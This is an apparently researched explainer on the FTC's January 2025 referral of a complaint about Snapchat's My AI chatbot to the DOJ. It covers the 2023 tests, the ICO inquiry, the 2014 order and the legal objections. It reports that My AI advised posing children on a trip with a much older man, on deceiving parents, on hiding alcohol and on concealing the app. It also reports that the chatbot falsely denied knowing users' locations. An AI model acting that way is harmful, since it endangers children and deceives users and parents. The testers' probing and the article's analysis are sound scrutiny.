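# The FTC's January 2025 referral of a complaint about Snapchat's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department

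## Snapchat's My AI chatbot and the concerns raised in 2023

On 16 January 2025, four days before a change of administration, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that it had referred a complaint against Snap, which runs Snapchat, to the Department of Justice (DOJ). According to the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025), the complaint concerns Snap's chatbot, My AI, and the "risks and harms" to young users that allegedly resulted from it. Neither agency has published the complaint, and no lawsuit followed. Snap says that the DOJ let its statutory deadline pass, that the complaint went back to the FTC, and that the FTC had taken no further action by early 2026.

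The FTC enforces federal consumer protection and competition law, and the DOJ represents the federal government in court. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025), the FTC must send the DOJ any case in which a company has violated an earlier settlement or the FTC wants civil penalties. A referral gives the DOJ a complaint to file, but it is not a lawsuit and does not establish that Snap broke the law.

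With the complaint under wraps, much of what outsiders know about the chatbot and young users dates from 2023, the year Snap launched it.

### How My AI works and who got it

My AI appears in Snapchat alongside users' other conversations and answers the text, photos and voice notes they send it. Snap built the interface, but at launch the replies came from a large language model made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Developers train such a model on vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. To write a reply, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats this until the reply is complete. Axios' *The public loves trying to push chatbots over the edge* (2023) says the technology "runs on probabilities more than rules". Further training and written instructions can make a bad answer less likely,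 but they can't rule it out.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later investigated My AI. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap sends OpenAI the user's message, some of the user's earlier messages, a note on whether the user's stated age is between 13 and 17, the user's city (if the user has granted access to location) and guidelines that Snap wrote. OpenAI's model uses these to generate a reply. Snap then checks the reply against a list of terms and, if it finds a match, shows an error message instead. Messages on certain subjects bring up vetted information and self-help resources, but the ICO redacted the subjects. When Snap's software detects that a user may want to buy something, Snap also sends the message to Microsoft, which supplies an advertisement to include in the reply.

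Snap gave the ICO this description in the second half of 2023, so it includes safeguards that Snap added after the first tests. The list of forbidden terms it describes catches crude language but is likely to miss terrible advice for a child if the wording is polite and friendly.

Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023, and on 27 February it released My AI to subscribers of Snapchat+, its $3.99-a-month paid tier. Papachristou (2023) reported in *Snapchat is getting into the AI game with an OpenAI/GPT-powered chatbot* that Snap would pin the chatbot to the top of the chat tab. On 19 April Snap made My AI free for everyone, and Fortune (2023) noted that it would appear above users' conversations with their friends.

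Minors had access to My AI from the first day, when it was open only to Snapchat+ subscribers. According to figures Snap gave the ICO, users aged 13 to 17 made up about 35.5% of My AI's average daily users between 1 March and 18 April 2023, before the general release. They were about 25.5% of daily active Snapchat+ subscribers in the UK that March, which suggests that teenage subscribers took up the chatbot more readily than adult subscribers did. In April, they made up about 13% of My AI's monthly users in the UK, but this doesn't show that teenagers lost interest, because the earlier figures count daily users. The ICO redacted the user counts behind all of these percentages.

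### The tests of March 2023

Later coverage repeatedly cites two separate tests from My AI's first weeks, and readers can easily confuse who did what.

Aza Raskin tested My AI by posing as a child who had met an older man. Raskin and Tristan Harris are co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the way technology companies compete for attention. On 9 March 2023 they spoke to a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers in San Francisco. The center's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) records the talk on video, and the transcript shows that Raskin read out his chat with My AI from earlier that day. He had typed that he had just met someone on Snapchat, and My AI replied enthusiastically. He added that the man was 18 years older, then that the man was planning a romantic getaway out of state, to a place he was keeping secret. My AI replied that it sounded like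 a lot of fun. Raskin then typed that the child's 13th birthday would fall during the trip and that the two were talking about having sex for the first time, and asked how to make it special. My AI advised the child to wait until she was ready and to practise safe sex, and then suggested "setting the mood with candles or music".

In a Twitter post the next day, Harris (2023) added that the chatbot had told the girl how to lie to her parents about the trip. Harris described another chat in which My AI explained to a child how to cover up a bruise before a visit from child protection services.

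Raskin signed up as a 13-year-old girl, but in the story he told the chatbot, the girl had not yet turned 13, so she was 12. The chat as Raskin read it out didn't give the man's age, only that he was 18 years older. Harris's post gives his age as 31, which is 13 plus 18.

Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, posed as a 15-year-old boy for the other test, which he published on 14 March. According to Plugged In's *My AI*, a guide for parents, the chatbot told Fowler how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana. When he said his parents wanted him to delete Snapchat, it also suggested ways to move the app to a device they wouldn't know about. Senator Michael Bennet (2023) included that second exchange in a letter he sent on 21 March to the heads of Snap, OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Bennet cited Fowler for this test and Harris for the other, and asked the companies,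 among other things, whether they had assessed the potential harms to younger users before release. Others were less careful with attribution, and by September 7NEWS (2023), an Australian broadcaster, was attributing the chat about the 31-year-old to "another user".

These chats prove that My AI could give such answers to someone who had described themselves as a child, but they are almost no help in estimating how often it did. The testers were looking for failures and published the striking ones, and nobody counted the harmless replies. The model also picks its words by probability, so the same question might have produced a better answer a minute later. Snap said in its defence that it had learned of many problems from people trying to trick the chatbot. That fits some of the screenshots from the time better than it fits Raskin's, because his only trick was to pretend to be a child, and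 he typed roughly what a child in that situation might type.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, later reviewed the chatbot in *My AI*. The review recalled advice on sexual intimacy and on where to hide beer that the chatbot had given to accounts set up to look underage, and the reviewers reported that they could still "easily recreate similar results". This is evidence of a persistent weakness, though again it doesn't show how often the chatbot gives such advice.

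### Snap's safeguards and its error figure

At launch, Snap's *Say Hi to My AI* (2023) warned users that the chatbot was "prone to hallucination", or making things up, and "can be tricked into saying just about anything". Snap apologised in advance and asked users not to share secrets with My AI or rely on it for advice. Yet Snap's help page, which Bennet quoted back to the company, promoted My AI as a tool to "offer advice on the perfect gift for your BFF's birthday".

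On 4 April, two weeks before the general release, Snap announced changes to My AI in *Early Learnings from My AI and New Safety Enhancements*. The chatbot would now take a user's age from the birthdate on the account, even if the user never mentioned it. Snap was adding OpenAI's moderation software to help it judge how serious harmful content was and temporarily lock out people who misused the chatbot. Within weeks, parents would be able to see whether and how often their teenager was talking to My AI through Family Center, a set of parental controls that both parent and teenager had to switch on.

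The age signal helps when a child doesn't mention being a child, but in both March tests the chat already included the user's age and the model still gave a bad answer. Raskin's chat mentioned a 13th birthday, and Fowler had told the chatbot that he was 15, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Snapchat's AI could be the creepiest chatbot yet*. Family Center, as Snap described it, would have shown a parent that a conversation had taken place, but not that it was about a trip with a grown man.

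In the same announcement, Snap gave its only figure on the problem, saying that its most recent analysis had found 0.01% of My AI's responses to be "non-conforming". Snap defined this as any text that mentions violence, illegal drugs, bullying or the sexual abuse of children, as well as sexually explicit language, hate speech and several kinds of derogatory or biased statements. It said the most common cases included replies in which My AI repeated a user's inappropriate words.

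So Snap was counting language, whereas the March tests examined advice. Snap's count may include harmless replies that echo a swear word but miss one that helps a girl deceive her parents about a trip, if it contains no terms from Snap's categories. The line about candles and music might well have been missed too. The share of replies unsuitable for a child could be lower than 0.01% or much higher, and Snap's figure doesn't show which.

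My AI handled so many messages that even a very low error rate could mean a very large number of errors. In September 2023, 7NEWS reported, citing Snapchat, that 150 million people had sent the chatbot over 10 billion messages. If it replied once to each of 10 billion messages, Snap's published error rate of 0.01% would mean one million errors, or one for every 150 users. This is only an illustration. Snap measured the rate among paying subscribers in the first weeks, when some of them were trying to break the chatbot, and then changed the safeguards and opened it to many more people. Because of rounding, 0.01% could also mean anywhere from about 500,000 to 1.5 million errors. Neither the error rate nor the message count is broken down by age.

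After the general release, users raised a different complaint, about location. When asked whether it knew where a user was, My AI would say that it had no access to that information. Fortune (2023) described screenshots, viewed more than a million times, in which it said so and then told the same user where to find the nearest McDonald's. A language model generates statements about itself by prediction, as it does any other text, so it can give a false denial without intending to deceive, but the user is just as misled. Snap published an explainer on My AI and location sharing on 25 April, and Utah later included location and data sharing in its own lawsuit.

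### The UK Information Commissioner's case

The ICO publicly examined My AI more closely than any other regulator, but its inquiry was narrower than the March tests. It asked whether Snap had properly carried out a data protection impact assessment, not whether My AI's replies were fit for children. UK law requires a company to complete this assessment before it handles personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The company must describe what it will do with the data, identify the dangers and set out how it will reduce them.

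Snap met the ICO on 20 April 2023, the day after the general release. The regulator then asked for the assessment, which Snap at first declined to share, calling it a "live document". The ICO sent a compulsory demand on 19 May and by 5 June had four full versions, the earliest dated 24 February, three days before launch. It opened a formal investigation in June.

On 6 October 2023, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice, which sets out provisional findings and lets the company respond. *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) gave the ICO's provisional view that Snap had not adequately assessed the technology's risks, particularly to children. The provisional findings included that Snap had not assessed the targeting of 13- to 17-year-olds for marketing and had not explained why it removed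 an in-app warning against sharing confidential information with the chatbot. A final notice could have forced Snap to withdraw My AI in the UK, where Snapchat had 21 million monthly users, until it produced an adequate assessment.

Four versions of Snap's risk assessment each rated the remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17, after safeguards, as "high" and marked it as accepted. When the remaining risk is high, UK law requires a company to consult the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), before it starts, and Snap hadn't. Snap said the "high" rating was a mistake. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said that the company had judged the risk to be medium, and that staff had copied the error from one version to the next without noticing. The ICO noted "some inconsistency" in Snap's account and remarked on how such an important error had survived four rounds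 of a process that Snap called rigorous, but it accepted the explanation.

Snap submitted a fifth, much more detailed assessment on 22 November 2023. On 21 May 2024 the ICO closed its investigation without an enforcement notice, finding that the new assessment complied with the law and that Snap had not broken the duty to consult. Stephen Almond, the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk, nonetheless called the investigation "a warning shot for industry" in *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024).

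Snap can fairly cite the outcome as clearance of its paperwork as it stood nine months after launch, but not as much more, because the ICO expressly made no findings on Snap's wider handling of data through My AI. The regulator had a daily log of problems with My AI's responses from April to June 2023. It cited the log to show that information about users' ethnic origin and sexual orientation was passing through the system, but did not address the quality of the responses.

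## What the FTC decided on 16 January 2025

The FTC took a much harsher view of My AI than the ICO had. At a closed meeting on 16 January 2025, almost eight months after the ICO closed its case, the FTC voted to refer a complaint against Snap to the DOJ.

### What a referral is

In a referral, the FTC tells the DOJ that it wants a case brought in court and hands over a complaint, which sets out its allegations. The DOJ then decides whether to file the complaint. After the FTC referred a complaint about TikTok in 2024, Senator Markey's office (2024) wrote to the Attorney General, who heads the DOJ, that the department was "now charged with reviewing that referral".

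In an investigation, which comes before a referral, FTC staff can demand documents, written answers and testimony, usually in private, and they may find nothing worth pursuing. A lawsuit starts only when the DOJ or the FTC files a complaint in court. A judge can then decide whether the company broke the law. Neither agency has filed a court complaint against Snap in this case.

The FTC may start an enforcement action when it has "reason to believe" that someone is breaking or has broken the law (FTC, 2025). Commissioners form this belief from the evidence their staff have gathered, before the company can contest that evidence in front of a judge. The belief is required to bring a case but does not establish how the case would end.

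In its statement on Snap, the FTC wrote that it had reason to believe the company "is violating or is about to violate the law". Federal law uses almost the same words for cases in which the FTC asks a court for an injunction, an order to stop doing something, so the complaint may have asked for one. But the FTC had used the same wording about TikTok in June 2024, and its lawyers may have reused it.

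### The 2014 order

Snap was already under FTC supervision because of a dispute about disappearing photos. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, complained to the FTC in 2013 after a researcher found that people could retrieve Snapchat photos that should have vanished (EPIC, 2015). The FTC announced charges in May 2014, alleging that Snapchat had deceived users about whether messages disappeared, how much personal data it collected and how well it protected that data. Earlier that year, a security breach had exposed the names and phone numbers of 4.6 million users, according to Entrepreneur's *Snapchat's Legal Woes to 'Disappear' After Reaching Settlement With the FTC*.

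Snapchat settled without admitting or denying the allegations. All five FTC commissioners at the time approved the final order, which took effect that December. The order, *In the Matter of Snapchat, Inc*, forbids the company to misrepresent how it protects users' information. It also requires a written privacy program that covers new and existing products, which an independent professional must assess every two years for 20 years. Snap had to send the FTC the first assessment but has to send later ones only if the agency asks. EPIC had urged the FTC to make the assessments public.

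The order runs until 23 December 2034. If the government sues in federal court over an alleged violation, its 20-year term restarts from the date of the suit, unless Snap wins. A suit filed in early 2025 that alleged a violation could have kept Snap under the order until 2045.

The order covers any communication that users send or store through Snap's products, including what a teenager types to My AI. Snap must also choose service providers that can protect the data and bind them by contract to do so, which matters when it passes messages to OpenAI. But the order is about privacy and does not require a chatbot to give a child decent advice, so the replies that testers got from My AI in 2023 could be appalling without violating it.

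### Why the case went to the DOJ

The FTC wrote that its investigation began "in connection with our order compliance review" and that it also looked into other possible violations of the FTC Act. In a compliance review, staff check whether a company is obeying an order. If they conclude that it isn't, they may recommend referring the matter to the DOJ for civil penalties, according to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Operating Manual Chapter 12 Compliance* (1998). For example, the FTC issued an order against Facebook in 2012, and in July 2019, after the FTC had notified the Attorney General, the United States sued the company for allegedly violating it, according to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order*.

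The FTC could have gone to court by itself if it had only wanted Snap to change My AI. The statute, in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, gives the FTC exclusive authority over its lawsuits for injunctions and for consumer redress, such as refunds, unless it authorises the Attorney General to bring them.

Before suing for civil penalties, however, the FTC must notify the Attorney General in writing and offer to consult. It can sue in its own name only if the Attorney General doesn't act in time. The duty to refer that Bloomberg Law described is therefore only a first step. Under the statute, the DOJ gets the first chance to bring the case but can't permanently block the FTC from suing.

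On the day of the vote, the maximum penalty was $51,744 for each violation of a final FTC order. The FTC's *Adjustments to Civil Penalty Amounts* (2025), an annual update for inflation, raised it to $53,088 the next day. The new maximum also covers earlier violations if a court sets the penalty after the change, so it would have applied to Snap. Nobody outside the case knows whether the FTC alleged that Snap violated the order, or how many violations it alleged.

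### Who voted for what

The FTC announced that it had voted 3-0-2 to issue the public statement, with three commissioners in favour, none against and two not voting. The announcement gave no separate count for the referral, but Bloomberg Law reported that all three Democratic commissioners voted to refer the case. The FTC recorded the two Republicans, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, as absent.

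Holyoak (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak Regarding Closed Commission Meeting*, wrote that she had voted against holding the meeting and then abstained from all its votes on non-public enforcement matters. She criticised FTC chair Lina Khan for disclosing the referral, but took no position on the merits of the complaint. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, also dissented from holding the meeting and refused to take part.

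Ferguson then went further in a second document, *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025), where he recorded "my opposition to this complaint" and attacked it on legal grounds.

Two commissioners dissented from the meeting, but only Ferguson opposed the complaint, and neither voted against it. It is therefore imprecise to say that both dissented from the referral. In a statement to the Los Angeles Times (2025), Snap referred to "a divided FTC", which is a fair description. The company also said that the vote took place "on the last day of this administration", but the administration had four days left.

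The tally alone doesn't show what an individual commissioner thought. In June 2024 the FTC also voted 3-0-2 to announce its TikTok referral, and the same two commissioners didn't vote. The FTC said that they had recused themselves that time, meaning they had formally stepped aside from the case.

### The objection to the meeting

Holyoak and Ferguson argued that an outgoing commission should prepare for the handover instead of pushing through its agenda. Holyoak counted more than thirty matters the FTC had voted on since 1 January, and found it hard to imagine that every commissioner had had time to consider each one. Ferguson wrote that at least one matter at the meeting had reached the commissioners less than a week before the vote. He saw this as a failure of the deliberation Congress wanted when it set up a commission of five members, with no more than three from the same party.

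Thirty matters in 16 days is a lot, but not all of them were new or difficult. Holyoak's count includes five complaints, a final rule and eight final consent orders. The FTC issues a final consent order after accepting a settlement and inviting public comments on it, so commissioners would have seen most of the substance before. Neither dissenter identified Snap's case as the one that arrived late or cited a rule that the meeting had broken.

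There is also some evidence that the Snap investigation was under way long before January. Its matter number is 232 3039. According to the *Federal Trade Commission Operating Manual Chapter Eighteen Support Services and Administrative Procedures*, the first two digits give the fiscal year in which the FTC opened the matter, the next two give the type of case (23 is consumer protection), and the last three give its place in that year's sequence. Snap's would be number 39 of fiscal 2023, which ran from October 2022 to September 2023.

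The FTC has since withdrawn the manual, partly because much of it didn't reflect actual practice, but the numbering system can be checked against the earlier Snapchat case, whose dates are known. Read the same way, that case's number, 132 3078, indicates a consumer protection matter from fiscal 2013, which fits with EPIC's 2013 complaint.

An FTC demand for information from OpenAI became public through a leak on 13 July 2023. A letter from Senator Ted Cruz, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2023), gives the demand's file number as 232-3044, five places after Snap's. If the FTC assigns file numbers in order, it had opened the Snap file by the time of the leak, at least 18 months before the vote.

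This weakens the suggestion that the investigation was rushed, but the decision still could have been. Staff could have worked on the case for 18 months and not given commissioners the draft complaint until the second week of January. The file number also doesn't prove that the case was about My AI from the start, because fiscal 2023 began almost five months before Snap launched the chatbot.

Holyoak also worried that new litigation would tie up the incoming administration's resources. That concern carries less weight for a referral than for a lawsuit, because a referral doesn't start litigation. Four days later the DOJ would be working for the new president, and it could still decide whether to file.

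### The decision to go public

Both sides agreed that the announcement was unusual. The FTC said it "does not typically make public" its referrals, and Ferguson wrote that they normally stay undisclosed until someone files the complaint in court. *FTC Elevates Snap AI Chatbot Case To DOJ* (Grande, 2025) called it a "rare step".

The majority said disclosure was "in the public interest" but didn't explain why. EPIC guessed in *Federal Trade Commission Refers Complaint to the Justice Department* (2025) that the FTC wanted to warn young people and parents about the risks of such chatbots.

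FTC policy lets commissioners disclose an investigation when they judge that the public interest calls for it. They also had a recent precedent, having announced the TikTok referral seven months earlier. The public got to see the allegations in that case about six weeks after the announcement, when the DOJ and the FTC sued TikTok and its parent company on 2 August 2024 (Gerut, 2024, *TikTok parent sued for ‘massive-scale invasions of children’s privacy’*).

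The FTC's announcement gave parents little useful warning about My AI. They could learn from it that the agency saw "risks and harms" to young users, but not what the chatbot had done or what to look out for. Snap had to defend itself against allegations that the public couldn't read, and Ferguson said he couldn't publish a detailed critique because the complaint wasn't public. The announcement also made it harder for the next administration to drop the case quietly, although the majority never gave that as a motive.

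### What the complaint may allege

Only a few facts about the complaint are documented, and anything more specific than what follows is inference. The complaint concerns Snap's deployment of My AI and the harm that allegedly resulted for young users. It applies Section 5 in a way that Ferguson considers both a misreading of the statute and a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Snap says the complaint "fails to identify any tangible harm".

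Section 5 covers deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The FTC's phrase "risks and harms" sounds more like unfairness. A charge that Snap had oversold My AI's safety would be about deception, and the complaint could include both kinds of charge. Ferguson's appeal to the First Amendment suggests that at least part of the complaint was about what My AI told young people, since free speech is a less obvious defence in a case purely about data handling.

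The matter number supports the same conclusion. Under the old manual, consumer protection staff could investigate a breach of an order under the order's existing number, and needed a new one only to look into practices that the order didn't cover. Snap's case has a new number, so if the FTC still followed that procedure, it was looking beyond the 2014 order by the summer of 2023.

The complaint probably didn't include a charge under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from children under 13. Bloomberg Law mentioned COPPA and described the case as "a potential child privacy lawsuit", but the FTC didn't mention the law when it announced the referral. In its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Bytedance/Musical.ly* (2024), on the TikTok referral, the FTC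 said that it had investigated possible violations of "COPPA and the FTC Act". Seven months later it used nearly the same sentence about Snap but left out COPPA. Ferguson didn't mention COPPA either. These omissions don't rule out a COPPA charge.

The FTC probably referred the case because it wanted civil penalties. Its list of civil penalties has entries for breaking an order and for certain knowing violations, but none for an ordinary first violation of Section 5. For that alone, the FTC could have gone to court without the DOJ. Without COPPA, the most likely basis for penalties is a breach of the 2014 order. Ferguson's silence about the order is only weak evidence against this, because he cited Section 5 as a whole, which includes the penalty for breaking an FTC order.

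But the FTC has never said that it found such a breach, and the statute would have allowed it to refer a case to the DOJ that the FTC could have brought alone. If the complaint did combine the two charges, the privacy charge would have carried the penalties, and the charge of harm to young users would have depended on the reading of Section 5 that Ferguson rejected.

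## The legal objections to the complaint and the answers to them

Ferguson objected in a single sentence that the complaint's use of Section 5 was "wrong as a matter of statutory interpretation" and "in direct conflict with the guarantees of the First Amendment". He promised a more detailed statement if the DOJ filed the complaint, but the DOJ never did. The majority published no legal argument either. Readers therefore have to reconstruct both sides' arguments from the statute, court rulings and Ferguson's other writings, and the commissioners may have had different arguments in mind.

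### What the FTC would have to prove under Section 5

To prove deception, the FTC must show that Snap was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters, but it does not have to show that anyone was actually misled, as Free Press (2026), a media policy nonprofit, noted in comments to the agency.

A practice can be unfair under the FTC Act without involving a misleading claim, but it must meet three conditions: it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

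For example, in the 2023 tests, My AI told a user who had said he was 15 how to hide the smell of alcohol. It is not known whether the complaint mentions this reply.

A deception charge over the chatbot's reply looks weak, because the FTC would need to show that the reply contradicts a claim Snap made. At launch Snap told users that My AI could be tricked into saying almost anything and that they shouldn't rely on its advice. The FTC would have a stronger case if Snap had told parents that the chatbot's answers were suitable for teenagers. Snap's April 2023 announcement that My AI would take account of users' ages comes closer to such a claim, but the FTC would still have to show how reasonable parents understood it.

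Unfairness, which requires substantial injury, fits the example better. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, responded to an FTC report on social media companies, including Snap. He objected to treating embarrassment or distress caused by targeted advertisements as a harm for the law to address, and noted that courts generally award damages for emotional injury only in extreme cases. That objection doesn't apply to the alcohol example because the danger there is physical. A 15-year-old who drinks and hides it from his parents may go on drinking.

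The words "likely to cause" mean that the FTC doesn't have to find an injured child, but it still needs proof that such an injury was likely. The 15-year-old was really a newspaper columnist, so the test put no child at risk. The FTC would need to know how often real teenagers got replies like this one, which Snap's chat records might show, and have some reason to think the teenagers acted on them. Snap could answer that a teenager can find the same tips with a search engine.

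Whether consumers could avoid the injury depends partly on who counts as the consumer. The teenager could have avoided it by not asking. But the law protects people who judge risks badly as well as those who judge them well, and a 15-year-old who wants to hide his drinking won't protect himself from advice on how to do it. Snap's warning about made-up answers doesn't help much here, because a tip for masking the smell of beer may be accurate, and an accurate tip would help him hide his drinking.

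His parents had even less chance to step in, because Snap's parental controls showed them at most that he was using My AI, not what it told him. Ferguson himself wrote that parents teach children to treat "don't tell your parents about this" as a red flag, and complained that the law gives parents no right to see the messages strangers send to teenagers. But he wanted Congress to address this by giving parents more control.

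The comparison of harms with benefits depends on how the FTC describes the practice. If the practice is offering My AI at all, Snap can cite everything that 150 million people used it for. If it is helping a self-declared 15-year-old hide alcohol, the benefit is close to nothing. The FTC would prefer the narrow description, but a filter strict enough to stop such replies might also block advice to a frightened teenager who asks what to do about a drunk friend. To win on this condition, the FTC would need evidence that Snap could have used a better safeguard without losing too many useful answers.

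Ferguson's 2024 statement is the best clue to his statutory objection. He criticised the FTC for accusing companies under "novel, dubious theories" instead of proposing better legislation for parents and children. He also wanted the agency to enforce existing laws "no differently" when a case involved AI. He may therefore have thought that the majority was stretching Section 5 to supervise what a chatbot talks about, which Congress had never authorised the FTC to do.

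The majority could have replied that Congress deliberately wrote the unfairness test in general terms and made no exception for software. Applying the law "no differently" to AI would then mean asking whether My AI met the three conditions. That reply seems right for the alcohol example. The statute can cover this sort of harm, and the FTC's difficulty would be proving it. But Ferguson had read the complaint, which the public has not seen, and it may have relied on a much stranger theory than this one.

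### The First Amendment argument

The free speech case against the complaint rests on three premises: My AI's replies are speech, the First Amendment protects Snap's design choices, and liability would punish Snap for content. If all three are true, the FTC would have great difficulty winning. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, published by the conservative think tank AEI, argues that if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most private claims for damages would fail unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement. Advice on hiding the smell of alcohol would be very unlikely to meet that test.

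Those who argue that My AI's replies are speech rely on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) reads the case as giving interactive software sold for profit full First Amendment protection, since the basic principles of free speech don't change when a new medium appears. *Brown* is especially awkward for the FTC because the Court said that minors have free speech rights of their own. The Court also found that California's studies hadn't proved that violent games cause aggression. Barthold's *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) likewise argues that AI output is speech and not conduct.

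But people write the dialogue in a video game, whereas nobody at Snap or OpenAI wrote the tip about alcohol or knew that My AI was about to give it. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, cites two rulings, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) and *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), in which federal courts protected AI-generated political speech. The rulings don't settle the matter for My AI, because in both cases people used AI to make content they wanted to publish themselves.

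A federal court in Florida faced the harder question of whether a chatbot's output is speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had allegedly become addicted to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. The company compared these characters to non-player characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage".

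The judge left the question of whether the chatbot's output was speech open for later in the case, and she let the company invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, an argument that Snap could use too. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, the law professor Eric Goldman called her doubt on this point "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong", because stringing words together is speech. He thought she could sensibly have asked who the speaker was. He also faulted her for not discussing *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which a court in Illinois had rejected, partly on First Amendment grounds, claims that the game Roblox addicted its users.

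A higher court is unlikely to review the *Garcia* ruling. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free speech group FIRE, explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal at that stage, and in January 2026 the parties announced a settlement. AEI still considers it unresolved whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. The issue has come up again in a lawsuit against OpenAI by the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, she alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and has told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company.

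**Does the First Amendment protect Snap's design choices?** In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas social media laws, the Supreme Court said that platforms engage in protected expression when they choose which posts to show and how to arrange them. It sent both cases back to the lower courts without a final decision on either law. The ACLU argues that AI developers make similar choices when they tell a model what to avoid, which sources to trust and what tone to take. Snap's guidelines for My AI fit that description quite well.

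It is odd to defend My AI's alcohol tip as Snap's editorial judgment, because Snap was trying to prevent such replies and has never said that it wanted My AI to give teenagers such advice. *Moody* also left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and don't apply the platform's own content standards. My AI has such standards, but a reply that violates them depends more on the user's question and the model's training than on anything Snap decided. Snap could fairly respond that newspapers don't lose their protection whenever they print something they regret, although a newspaper has at least chosen to print it.

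Whether liability would punish content depends on what the FTC alleged. A charge that My AI gave children harmful advice is the most open to this objection, because nobody can tell a harmful reply from a harmless one without reading it. If the replies are protected speech, a court would probably reject such a charge unless the FTC could show that the restriction was necessary to protect children and that no milder one would work.

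A charge that Snap released the chatbot to minors without adequate testing concerns the company's conduct before My AI produced any replies. It still raises a speech problem, since a court would need some idea of which replies the tests should have caught. Judge Conway drew a similar distinction in *Garcia* when she allowed product liability claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not about the ideas expressed in it. Goldman's blog calls that distinction "illusory", arguing that app design is itself expression and that one can't discuss a defect without discussing what the app does. He has a point about some features, but testing a product before giving it to 13-year-olds expresses very little.

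Claims about false safety promises are stronger, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial statements. In *Garcia*, the court also let claims about deceptive marketing go ahead. Claims about Snap's use of teenagers' data, such as passing messages to Microsoft to select advertisements, are stronger too. Even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three nonprofits that strongly oppose FTC control over AI answers, accept that the agency has "ample authority" over AI companies' data practices and marketing claims.

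Ferguson's First Amendment objection is serious if the complaint targeted My AI's replies, but weak if it targeted Snap's promises or its handling of data. In either case, his phrase "direct conflict" sounds too confident, because four months later a federal judge considered the same defence and wouldn't accept even its first premise without more argument.

### Snap's response

Snap answered on the day of the announcement. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *Divided FTC Refers Complaint Against Snap's AI Chatbot to Justice Department*, the company said it had worked to make My AI beneficial and had been open about what it could and couldn't do. It said the complaint ignored these efforts, was "based on inaccuracies" and lacked "concrete evidence". It also said the complaint identified no tangible harm, raised "serious First Amendment concerns" and would stifle innovation and competition. Snap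 objected to the timing too, saying incorrectly that the vote took place on the administration's last day, and said it looked forward to working with the new administration on AI policy. A spokesperson told Reuters that My AI had "rigorous safety and privacy processes", as Ward and Chiacu reported in *US FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot*.

Outsiders can check some of Snap's other claims. The blunt warnings it published at launch give some support to its claim of openness, though My AI's false denials about users' locations count against it. Snap's use of "rigorous" is harder to accept, because it had used the same word with the ICO to describe a process that failed to catch a wrong risk rating four times.

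Nobody can check Snap's claims of inaccuracies and missing evidence without reading the complaint. Snap's description suggests that it knew the complaint's contents, but it hasn't named any errors. Its remark about tangible harm would matter less than it sounds even if it were true, because an unfairness charge can rest on likely injury and a deception charge doesn't require injury.

### Ferguson's 2026 proposal on AI answers

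Ferguson later became FTC chairman, and in July 2026 the agency proposed using Section 5 against AI companies over their chatbots' answers. The proposal, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was open for comment until 31 July. The FTC voted 2-0 to publish it after President Trump ordered the agency to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Such a statement tells companies how the FTC intends to apply the law but doesn't create new obligations by itself.

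According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC argues that AI companies have promised consumers the best and most accurate answers their systems can give, and cites marketing by Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The agency says consumers trust these answers, and cites a figure that over 90% of users don't check them further. It concludes that companies which "steer the outputs of their AI systems toward unexpected objectives" are likely to deceive consumers (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy*, 2026).

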